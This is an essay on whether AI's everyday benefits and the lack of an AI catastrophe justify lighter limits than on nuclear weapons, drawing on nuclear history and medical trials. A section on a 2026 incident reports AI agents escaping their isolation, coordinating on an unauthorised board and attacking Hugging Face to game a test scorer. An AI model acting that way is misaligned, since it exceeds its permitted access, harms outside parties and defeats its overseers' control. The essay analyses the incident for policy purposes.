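# AI's Benefits, the Comparison with Nuclear Weapons, and the Case for Restraint

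## The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, and the argument drawn from it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise requires human thought, such as writing text and computer code, answering questions, helping doctors and teachers, and carrying out tasks on a computer for its user. Since the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, politicians, scientists and the heads of AI companies have often compared AI with nuclear weapons because of the harm that more advanced systems might cause and the rivalry between the United States and China to build them. But AI has caused no disaster on the scale of the nuclear bombings that destroyed two cities in 1945, and unlike nuclear weapons, it is useful to many people in their everyday lives. Some conclude from this that AI needs lighter limits than nuclear weapons do.

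Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, set out the likenesses and differences in a table. Both technologies, on their list, pose catastrophic risks, have military applications and have led to arms races. Among the features of AI alone they put that it "is general purpose" and that it "has not yet caused mass deaths". Most of their other differences concern who holds the technology and how it spreads: private companies lead the field, many models are openly available, and costs are falling fast. But the entries on usefulness and on deaths are the ones that matter for the case for lighter limits, which runs in five steps:

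1. Nuclear weapons have shown the catastrophe they can cause, and AI has not.
2. AI brings wide everyday benefits, and nuclear weapons do not.
3. So AI seems less catastrophic than nuclear weapons.
4. So people and states accept fewer limits on AI.
5. So fewer limits on AI are justified.

Steps 3 and 4 are claims about psychology and politics that surveys or the history of legislation could disprove. Step 5 is a claim about what people ought to do, and it does not follow from the others. A danger can seem small only because nobody has met it yet, and people can refuse a limit that they have good reason to accept. Step 5 follows only if AI is also less dangerous, or if the benefits lost to stricter limits would outweigh the harm those limits prevent. Either claim might be true, but steps 1 to 4 do not establish it.

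Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, has made most of this argument in interviews. In The Diary Of CEO's podcast *Godfather of AI* (2025), he said that the atomic bomb "was really only good for one thing", whereas AI would be magnificent in healthcare, education and almost any industry with data to use. He predicted, "We're not going to stop it because it's too good for too many things", and gave its value for what he called battle robots as another reason. He went further in PBS's *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*, saying that stopping would be "a big mistake" because of the good applications. Yet when Bloomberg TV asked whether he would stop AI if he could, he answered "I don't know", according to NDTV's *Elon Musk will get richer, many will lose jobs*.

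Hinton gets to step 4 without step 3. He does not consider AI less catastrophic than nuclear weapons. He offers only a gut estimate, a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. He also puts little weight on demonstration. He told the interviewer that even without the pictures of Hiroshima, it was obvious that the bomb was very big and very dangerous.

Others also reach step 4 without relying on step 3. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that a competent security official might well call powerful AI the most serious national security threat in a century. He nevertheless called the technology "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will struggle to restrain it at all. In ABC News' *Gov. Pritzker* (2026), Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois described AI as "dangerous on the level of nuclear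 weapons" but said there was no need to shut it down entirely. Usefulness can directly weaken the will to limit a technology, even when people recognise the danger, so an opponent who refuted step 3 and persuaded everyone that AI is as dangerous as the bomb would still not have refuted step 4.

Amodei also argues that stopping isn't feasible. If companies in democratic countries stopped, he says, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he sees no way to enforce a halt. A limit that nobody can enforce may be bad policy however great the risk. This argument would apply equally to a technology whose only benefits were military.

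### Grades of restraint

Restraint means deliberately limiting a technology's use, spread or development. The mildest form is rules on use, which forbid certain acts but let anyone have the technology. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi pledged not to steal intellectual property through cyber operations, though neither country could stop the other from acquiring the means to do so. Klyman and Piliero propose a similar American and Chinese statement on AI in influence operations. Rules on access limit who may have a technology or its ingredients, as American export controls on advanced computer chips do. Rules on development apply to the technology's developers. Klyman and Piliero suggest requiring companies to assess an advanced system's risks in a secure facility before releasing it, and the law that Pritzker signed in July 2026 requires AI companies to have outsiders audit their safety plans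 every year and to report safety incidents to the state.

A pause halts development for a set time or until the makers meet some condition. A ban has no end date, but it can apply to just part of a technology. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* defines it more strictly, as AI that surpasses humans in every cognitive field. Pritzker rejects Sanders's proposal as impossible, arguing that AI already exists. That would be a better objection to a ban on all AI than to a ban on a kind that does not yet exist.

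These grades matter to step 5, because "fewer limits" can mean anything from no ban to no audits. Hinton thinks stopping AI would be a mistake, but he wants strong regulation of the companies that build it. Amodei thinks stopping is untenable, and he favours chip export controls and limited rules now, with much stronger measures if evidence of imminent danger appears. The benefits of AI may well be a good reason not to ban the whole technology, but a separate argument is needed to show that they are a reason not to require audits.

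### How a bomb, a reactor and an AI model differ

A dual-use technology has both peaceful and harmful uses. Nuclear technology is dual-use because chain reactions drive both power stations and bombs. AI is dual-use too, but it is also a general-purpose technology, which people use across most of the economy, as they use electricity. Step 2 gains some of its force from comparing different kinds of things. A nuclear weapon is a harmful application of a dual-use technology, whereas "AI" refers to an entire technology, including both its good and bad uses. It would be fairer to compare nuclear weapons with autonomous weapons or models adapted to design pathogens, and to compare AI with nuclear technology as a whole, including power stations. The contrast would then be less stark, but it would remain because AI has far more uses than nuclear technology.

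The three things also differ in how they can be controlled. A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium, which a state makes with centrifuges, or plutonium, which it extracts from spent reactor fuel. Both processes take industrial plants and specialists that foreign intelligence agencies can watch. A power reactor relies on the same physics, but its owner can run it without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. Suppliers can therefore permit the reactor and withhold the technology for enrichment and plutonium extraction. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, whose governments receive fuel for light-water reactors and agree not to enrich uranium themselves.

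An AI model is, physically, a very large file of numbers. A developer produces it by training, a long computation on specialised chips. At this stage AI resembles a bomb in that both depend on scarce equipment that governments can try to control. The likeness ends after training, because anyone who has the file can copy it, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it openly. Users can cheaply remove its safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on data they choose. A supplier also cannot restrict a model to peaceful uses. Klyman and Piliero give the example of a system that helps scientists find new drugs and could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Separability, the degree to which governments can limit a technology's harmful uses without losing its beneficial ones, is therefore lower for AI than for reactors. AI also differs from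 nuclear weapons in who builds it. In 2023 companies built 51 notable models and governments built two.

### Who uses the comparison, and for what

For *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that draws lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found 43 studies. They fall into four groups. Some scholars study the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945. Others adapt Cold War strategy. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, turn mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each great power does not try to seize superintelligence because its rivals could sabotage its computing centres. Researchers in a third, larger group ask whether AI needs a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear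 sites, or treaties like those on nuclear arms. The newest group of studies covers domestic safety rules for nuclear power, which require an operator to show in advance that certain risks stay below a fixed threshold.

The studies of 1938 to 1945 are relevant to step 1. In those years physicists knew that an atomic bomb was possible in theory, but nobody had built one, so nuclear weapons had caused no catastrophe, as is true of AI now. One of the physicists, Leó Szilárd, tried to persuade colleagues to keep fission research secret before a bomb existed. He had limited success at best, according to one of the studies in the review, but few people would now say he was wrong to worry. If superintelligence is the right counterpart to the bomb, then AI is now where nuclear physics was in 1939, and the lack of an AI catastrophe so far is little evidence about what comes later.

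The comparison is common outside universities. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, says it has prevailed over more than fifty other analogies, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials. She also shows that people use it for opposite purposes. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs, to race to advanced AI. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". People who want restraint draw on later nuclear history. Pritzker (2026), in *March Us Toward the Summit, Not the Chasm*, proposes the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which was meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, as the model for guardrails on AI. Diaz-Maurin (2026), in *AI for peace*, reports on an assembly at the Vatican where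 Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders urged governments to halt the nuclear and AI arms races together. Someone who likens AI to the bomb can therefore argue for building it first as readily as for limiting it.

### The dispute over the analogy

The most thorough attack on the nuclear model is AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), which Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania co-wrote. He and his co-author first point out that AI has uses in every sector, while nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy. They then argue that AI has no ingredient that its holders can keep from everyone else. Advanced chips come closest, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced ones. But smugglers have moved large numbers of restricted chips into China, competitors will eventually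 catch up, and better algorithms reduce the need for the best hardware. Finally, they argue that a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even a crude one changes its position in the world, whereas AI's strategic value rises gradually with its performance. They would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration.

Most of this is persuasive as a case against copying the non-proliferation regime. It is weaker as a case for leaving AI alone, and the two authors do not present it as one. The Food and Drug Administration keeps a new medicine off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and works, which is a stricter rule than any AI company faced when they wrote. They also concede that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, which would make the value of AI binary after all,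 but they set this possibility aside because they consider the concept ambiguous and unproven. Many people who compare AI to nuclear weapons are worried about superintelligence, so on this point the two sides are partly discussing different things.

Gibbons criticises the analogy from the other direction. She grants that it captures one danger well, which is that one person can make an enormous decision. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But she argues that the comparison hides how the harm would arise. A warhead does its damage directly, while a model does it after release, when malicious people use it at scale. She wants to give the US government time to deal with those threats. A reader could therefore accept every difference between AI and the bomb and still favour more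 caution, as Gibbons does. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, makes a further criticism, that the image of nuclear war encourages all-or-nothing thinking. It proposes nuclear winter, with its uncertain cascade of failures through global systems, as the better nuclear parallel for what AI is already doing to public trust and democratic debate.

Hatz replies to the critics that an analogy can be useful because of the differences it brings out. Scholars who asked whether an IAEA for AI would work found that inspectors cannot track software as they track uranium, so several of them turned to chips, which are physical objects made by only a few manufacturers. The Baruch Plan, an early American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed in part because the Soviet Union thought it would lock in American dominance, and anyone drafting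 an AI treaty can learn from that without believing that AI resembles plutonium. Hatz adds that the radical schemes of the 1940s make equally ambitious ideas for AI easier to discuss. Her reply is a good one, but the way she selected studies limits the evidence for it. She included only studies that engage with a nuclear case or theory and draw recommendations for AI from it, so the 43 she reviewed were unlikely to include work by scholars who had examined the analogy and found nothing in it to use.

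Some nuclear specialists already work in the way she describes. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) discusses verification, which means checking that the parties to an agreement keep to it. Drawing on the nuclear record, he advises settling the tedious definitions and beginning the technical work now, even while a political opening seems unlikely.

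## Demonstrated catastrophe in the nuclear case and in AI

Step 1 of the argument is that there has been a demonstrated catastrophe with nuclear weapons but not with AI. A demonstrated catastrophe is mass harm that has already happened, plainly came from the technology, and is known to everyone. People learn from it how large the harm can be and what caused it. They also learn that everyone else knows this, which matters because a government that thinks it alone has noticed a danger cannot expect its rivals to accept limits.

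### What the bombs of 1945 showed

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. Estimates of the death toll cluster around two totals, according to *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* (2020), by the historian Alex Wellerstein. In the 1940s, the American government and military estimated about 110,000 deaths, with around 70,000 in Hiroshima and 40,000 in Nagasaki. Japanese and foreign scientists re-examined the evidence in the 1970s and estimated about 210,000, adding people the first count had missed, such as Korean forced labourers and commuters. The estimates depend heavily on how many people were in each city when it was bombed, which nobody knows. Wellerstein sees no good reason to average the two totals.

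This uncertainty hardly weakened the demonstration, because a single bomb had done damage comparable to that of a raid by hundreds of bombers. In March 1945, nearly 300 American bombers had burned much of Tokyo in one night and killed perhaps 100,000 people. After Hiroshima, anyone could see that a country might one day build enough atomic bombs to repeat that damage many times.

There was also no doubt about the cause, which President Truman announced sixteen hours after the Hiroshima attack. American investigators later worked out, partly from school records, how the death rate fell with distance from the explosion. About one kilometre away, roughly 98 percent of schoolchildren had died.

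Newspapers around the world reported the bomb's power within a day or so, and Emperor Hirohito referred to it when he announced Japan's surrender on 15 August. Its effects on people took longer to become widely known. American occupation censors kept much of this information out of the Japanese press, and many Americans first read about the survivors in John Hersey's *Hiroshima*, which filled a whole issue of the *New Yorker* a year later. But by the end of 1946, no major government could doubt what the weapon did, or that other major governments knew it too.

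### Warnings before a bomb existed

If restraint depends on demonstration, then warnings before 1945 should have failed and efforts afterwards should have gone better. The warnings did fail, and Szilárd, one of the first people to see the danger, helped to start the American programme. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and assigned his patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. One study that Hatz reviews finds that his later campaign for secrecy among physicists probably helped to bring about wartime censorship of their research and made them more alert to its uses. But he also feared a German bomb, and in 1939 he helped to draft the letter in which Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to take an interest in uranium.

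The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that Bohr wanted the Americans to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin negotiating international control, because he expected an arms race otherwise. He did not say how such control would work. In September Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to keep the project secret and to look into Bohr's activities.

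That same month Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the officials in charge of American wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American military planners. Bush and Conant were off by only about a year, and they could make their forecast before anyone had exploded a bomb because they understood the physics.

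### The plan for international control

After Hiroshima, ideas like Bohr's became official American policy. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The US State Department then set up a committee under Dean Acheson, one of its senior officials, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. They asked a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to draft a plan.

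The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which a group of consultants finished in March 1946, held that inspection alone would not work. An agency that only policed other people's laboratories would not know enough to recognise new threats, as a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory explains. The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's supply of uranium and similar materials and be the only body allowed to do work that could lead to a weapon. Countries could keep their power stations and peaceful research, using fuel that the consultants wrongly believed nobody could turn into a bomb. The authority would spread its plants across many countries so that no state would have a large lead if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in phases.

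Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American plan to the commission in June 1946. He told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. But he had changed the plan in ways that made it harder for the Soviet Union to accept. No member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator, which might include atomic attack. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, so the Soviet Union would reveal secrets early, when the United States had given up very little and could still withdraw. Baruch also left most mining and refining to private companies.

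Within days, Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union with a plan to ban atomic weapons and require their owners to destroy them within three months. It kept the veto and left each country to punish violators under its own laws. The two governments could not agree on whether the United States would disarm or the Soviet Union would open its territory first. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that both were soon negotiating mainly for propaganda. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Negotiations continued until the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, according to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed only in 1957.

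Both sides knew what the bomb had done, and each knew that the other knew, yet the plan failed. Zaidi and Dafoe think it failed for several reasons, each perhaps sufficient: the two powers had conflicting interests around the world, they expected quite different things from an agreement, and they had mistrusted each other since early 1945. The bombings did help to win a hearing for proposals that would normally have seemed naive. But so did the experience of a terrible war, the founding of the United Nations and the new prestige of the atomic scientists, so it is hard to say how much the bombings contributed.

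The bombings also showed governments how useful such a weapon could be. The Soviet Union sped up its programme after August 1945, and Britain restarted the one it had paused. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959. The total peaked at about 70,000 in 1986.

There is a better case that the demonstration restrained the use of the bomb. On 10 August 1945 Truman ordered that nobody drop a third one without his express permission, and he told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Another LessWrong essay, *AI Hiroshima (Does A Vivid Example Of Destruction Forestall Apocalypse?)*, argues that the example of the two cities helped prevent a war between the superpowers, because leaders who had never seen such destruction would have found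 it easier to order. By its own account, the essay relies on prior belief alone. Its view is plausible, but fear of retaliation would also explain why neither superpower attacked the other, and there is no way to test what would have happened without Hiroshima.

### Fallout, Cuba and the test ban

The first important limit on nuclear weapons came eighteen years after Hiroshima, and two later events did more than the bombing to bring it about. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was equal to 15 million tons of TNT, not the roughly 6 million its designers expected, because a form of lithium they had assumed was inert added to the reaction. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September.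 Within weeks of the test, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing, and tens of millions of Japanese signed petitions against the bomb.

Castle Bravo killed very few people compared with Hiroshima, but its harm was easy to trace and reached people far from any war. Over the following years scientists found strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, in milk and in children's teeth thousands of miles from the test sites. People also fear radiation more than death tolls alone would explain. In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened talks on a test ban and stopped testing while they negotiated. They could not agree on how many inspectors to allow on Soviet soil, and in 1961 the Soviet Union began testing again.

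In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two countries were close to war. President Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The treaty needed no inspectors because it still allowed underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad.

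The test ban reduced fallout, the harm that Castle Bravo had made visible, but it did not stop the arms race. The United States alone then carried out hundreds of underground tests, and both arsenals kept growing. Treaties between the superpowers in the 1970s did little to shrink the arsenals either, though *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, credits those treaties with preparing the way for deeper cuts later.

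The Cuban crisis counts against the view that restraint needs a demonstrated catastrophe. No bomb fell on a city, but the fright still helped bring both governments back to negotiations. According to one work in Hatz's review, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. That is true of the plans of 1946, but the limits that governments accepted owed at least as much to fallout and the near-war over Cuba.

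### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI has had no Hiroshima, but two events in 2026 have led people to ask whether it has had something like Castle Bravo or the Cuban missile crisis. In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The models worked as agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and OpenAI intended to isolate most of them from one another and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 agents got round these restrictions and exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

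The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They could already produce the required answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. It did not, so the attack gained them nothing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and for the world. In debates about AI, a warning shot is an event that does limited harm and reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act.

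The harm was small. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, but nobody was hurt. They also never copied themselves out of OpenAI's computers, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out. Such a limited incident makes it hard to infer the scale of a worse one. After Hiroshima, physicists could calculate what a bomb ten times as powerful would do to a city, but nobody can make a similar calculation from the Hugging Face break-in for agents ten times as capable.

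OpenAI says that no human directed the attack, but people disagree about what to blame. *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep, who points out that people designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and kept it running after the first warning signs. That is fair, but people also chose to drop the bomb on Hiroshima, and that did not make the bomb any less dangerous. In the Hugging Face case, though, the danger is loss of control, so it matters whether a more careful company would have kept its agents contained. METR's inquiry was too narrow to answer this. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, did not examine the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

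The incident falls furthest short of 1945 in creating common knowledge. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes readers who dismissed it as a marketing stunt or argued that software without intentions is nothing to worry about. Some experts were suspicious too. Marcus Hutchins, a well-known security researcher, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's announcement was more publicity than admission of fault. The company's early silence did not help. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. The report appeared five weeks after OpenAI first admitted its part in the incident.

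People inside the industry reacted differently to the incident. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security incident he had felt "viscerally" and said the company had paused training. Soon afterwards, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow the automation of AI research. The incident may have prompted some of them to sign, though the timing alone cannot prove it. If so, its effect was more like that of the Cuban missile crisis than Hiroshima, because it alarmed the people closest to the danger but left much of the public unconvinced.

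### The school strike in Minab

The second event killed far more people, but AI's role in it is much less certain. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab. A United Nations mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Other counts are higher, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives more than 170. *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes the strike as the worst harm to civilians from American operations in decades.

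American forces used an AI program, the Maven Smart System, to identify targets in Iran and help choose weapons. At first nobody had shown that it played any part in the strike on the school in Minab, and GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* cited the strike as a case of people blaming AI without evidence. Bloomberg has since reported, citing sources involved in the military's internal review, that Maven did recommend the site. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises their account. They said military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and some officers trusted its recommendations too much. They also said specialists in preventing civilian harm, whose numbers the Pentagon had reduced, never assessed the site. By late October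 the Pentagon had not published its findings.

The scale of the harm at Minab is known well enough, as is the fact that missiles caused it. It is still unclear whether the children would have lived if Maven had not existed. The record was already wrong, and officers working from it by hand might have chosen the same target. They might also have noticed the mistake if they had spent hours on the list. Until investigators can say which is more likely, people can cite the same facts to blame either AI or bad records.

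The military's response shows how little agreement there is about the lesson. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), US Central Command tightened its procedures after the strike and expanded its use of AI, this time to check intelligence. That may be sensible if outdated records were the main problem. The nuclear case has no equivalent, since no government responded to Hiroshima by proposing more atomic bombs to protect cities from accidental bombing.

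### Why the absence of a catastrophe may mean little

Step 1 is therefore true as a statement about the record. Zaidi and Dafoe list the lack of a "visceral example of danger" among the ways AI may differ from nuclear weapons, and they warn that future technologies may not cause such harm until after the time to govern them has come. If an AI system killed everyone, or took control in a way that nobody could undo, it would be too late to set limits. A policy of waiting for a demonstration would therefore give no protection against the worst outcomes.

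A calculation shows when the absence of a catastrophe is reassuring and when it is not. Suppose someone gives a 10 percent probability to the claim that AI of the kind people have used since late 2022 has a one in five chance of causing a catastrophe each year. If the claim is true, the probability of getting through four years without one is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41. If it is false, and nothing else would make AI cause a catastrophe, that probability is 1. After four quiet years the claim's probability should therefore fall from 10 percent to about 4 percent:

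(0.1 × 0.41) ÷ (0.1 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.04

The probability that superintelligence would cause a catastrophe soon after somebody built it stays at 10 percent. Nobody has built it, so four years without a catastrophe were just as likely whether or not the claim is true. The good record of chatbots is evidence against the view that chatbots are deadly, but it is very weak evidence about much more capable systems.

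Nuclear weapons raise the same problem. Hiroshima demonstrated the effect of one small bomb on a country that could not retaliate. Nobody has seen a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states, which was the main danger that the treaties of the 1960s and 1970s addressed. People who take that danger seriously rely on calculation and near misses, as do people who worry about superintelligence. The contrast in step 1 is therefore smaller than it looks, although forecasts about nuclear war have a foundation in two destroyed cities and well-understood physics that forecasts about superintelligence lack.

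Scott Alexander responds to a variation on the argument from absence, that the danger from AI must be modest because the first rogue AI agents did little damage. He compares this to a patient diagnosed with early cancer who takes comfort in having only a mild cough. The cough confirms that the disease is real, and doctors already know that it gets worse. The comparison works only for someone who already has good reason to expect the danger to grow. Alexander's reason is that AI has kept getting more capable, and people already know how much harm hacking can do. That is enough to expect more serious break-ins, but expecting human extinction requires further claims about what very capable systems would try to do and whether anyone could stop them.

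Alexander adds that a real superintelligence would understand how useful warning shots are to its opponents and would try not to give any. That could be true, but the absence of warning shots is not evidence for a theory that predicts none before the disaster, and this is the sceptics' best reply.

### What could count as evidence instead

If the mere possibility of an irreversible disaster justified stopping a technology, it would justify stopping almost any new one, since somebody can always describe a way for it to end the world. Fear of an undemonstrated catastrophe therefore needs some support other than the size of the possible harm.

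Physicists on the Manhattan Project used calculation to check a predicted catastrophe. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Nobody could test this safely, so Hans Bethe and others calculated how much energy such a reaction would release and how much it would lose as radiation. They found that the losses would be far too great for it to spread. The project went ahead, and the atmosphere did not ignite. But physicists' calculations were not always reliable, and the Castle Bravo bomb exploded with two and a half times the expected force.

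For AI, the most direct substitute for a demonstration is a test whose result could count against either side. A test that finds an agent attacking systems outside its assigned task is evidence of danger only if harmless agents would not usually do the same. Those who predict danger should also say beforehand which results would make them less worried, such as agents reliably giving up when they have an impossible task and every chance to cheat. By this standard, the Hugging Face incident is some evidence of danger. Hendrix (2026), in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, notes that the company itself said the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting. People who had dismissed the idea of agents breaking into other companies unprompted were wrong.

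Near misses are useful for the same reason, if somebody records all of them and not only the ones that reach the news. Airlines and regulators have long collected reports of near misses because crashes are too rare to learn enough from. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies. Without a full log, nobody can tell whether such cases are becoming more common or people are just looking harder for them.

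The third kind of evidence is an account of the mechanism, which would let people predict a harm before it occurs. OpenAI's investigation provides part of one. Its agents had encountered 198 test tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed on the message board came from that group. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more frequent, and the training rewarded some of them. If this explanation is correct, agents that can safely abandon an impossible task should cheat less, a prediction researchers can check. The explanation covers how training can produce agents that break rules to get a high score, but nobody has anything like Bethe's calculation to show whether the same process would lead a far more capable system to take power from people.

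Scientific models can also influence governments without a disaster to confirm them. In the early 1980s scientists calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world, an effect they named nuclear winter. Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union when the world's arsenals began to shrink, later said that these studies had been a great stimulus to him.

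### Harm without a single event

The CISAC essay on nuclear winter questions the assumption, made in the discussion so far, that an AI catastrophe would be a single event. Its examples of harm already under way are disinformation that spreads distrust, social media algorithms that deepen political divisions, and large volumes of synthetic images and text that weaken people's shared sense of what is real.

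Harm of this kind might never produce a demonstration. It has no date or death toll, and AI would be only one cause among several, since distrust and political division were growing before chatbots existed. People could live through a great deal of it without agreeing that anything had happened. For the same reasons, the claim is easy to overstate, since almost any bad trend of the past few years could be attributed to AI. But gradual harm leaves time to measure it and change course, which an irreversible loss of control would not. Scientists established that smoking kills by comparing death rates among smokers and non-smokers over many years, without any single disaster as evidence. Researchers who want to know how AI affects public trust will need similar comparisons between groups or countries that adopted it at different times.

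## What AI's benefits in medicine, education and the economy amount to

Step 2 of the argument is that AI brings wide everyday benefits and nuclear weapons do not. Few people doubt that AI is useful, but the case for lighter limits depends on how useful it is, because its supporters weigh the benefits against a possible catastrophe. These benefits are either realised, meaning researchers have measured them in use, or promised, meaning people expect them from later, more capable systems. Dario Amodei made one of the boldest promises in a 2024 essay, predicting that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten, and no benefit measured so far comes close to that.

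### Medicine

Some of the best evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either that procedure or screening with AI. The software rated how risky each examination looked, sent it to one or two radiologists based on that rating, and helped them spot suspicious areas.

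In a breast-screening trial, radiologists with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, against 73.8 percent for radiologists without it. False alarms were equally rare in both groups. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that, in earlier results from the same trial, AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. That saving may matter as much as the extra cancers detected. Germany's programme has two radiologists read each mammogram, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a shortage of radiologists there just as new guidelines recommend screening more age groups.

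The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. A fall in interval cancers would be better evidence of saved lives than a rise in detection, because some of the extra cancers that screening finds would never have harmed anyone. Women screened with AI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, 12 percent fewer than the 1.76 per 1,000 among women screened without it. But the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, so chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers had set out to show that AI was at most 20 percent worse on this measure, and they narrowly succeeded. The medical news site ecancer reported that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years, but the trial did not establish this.

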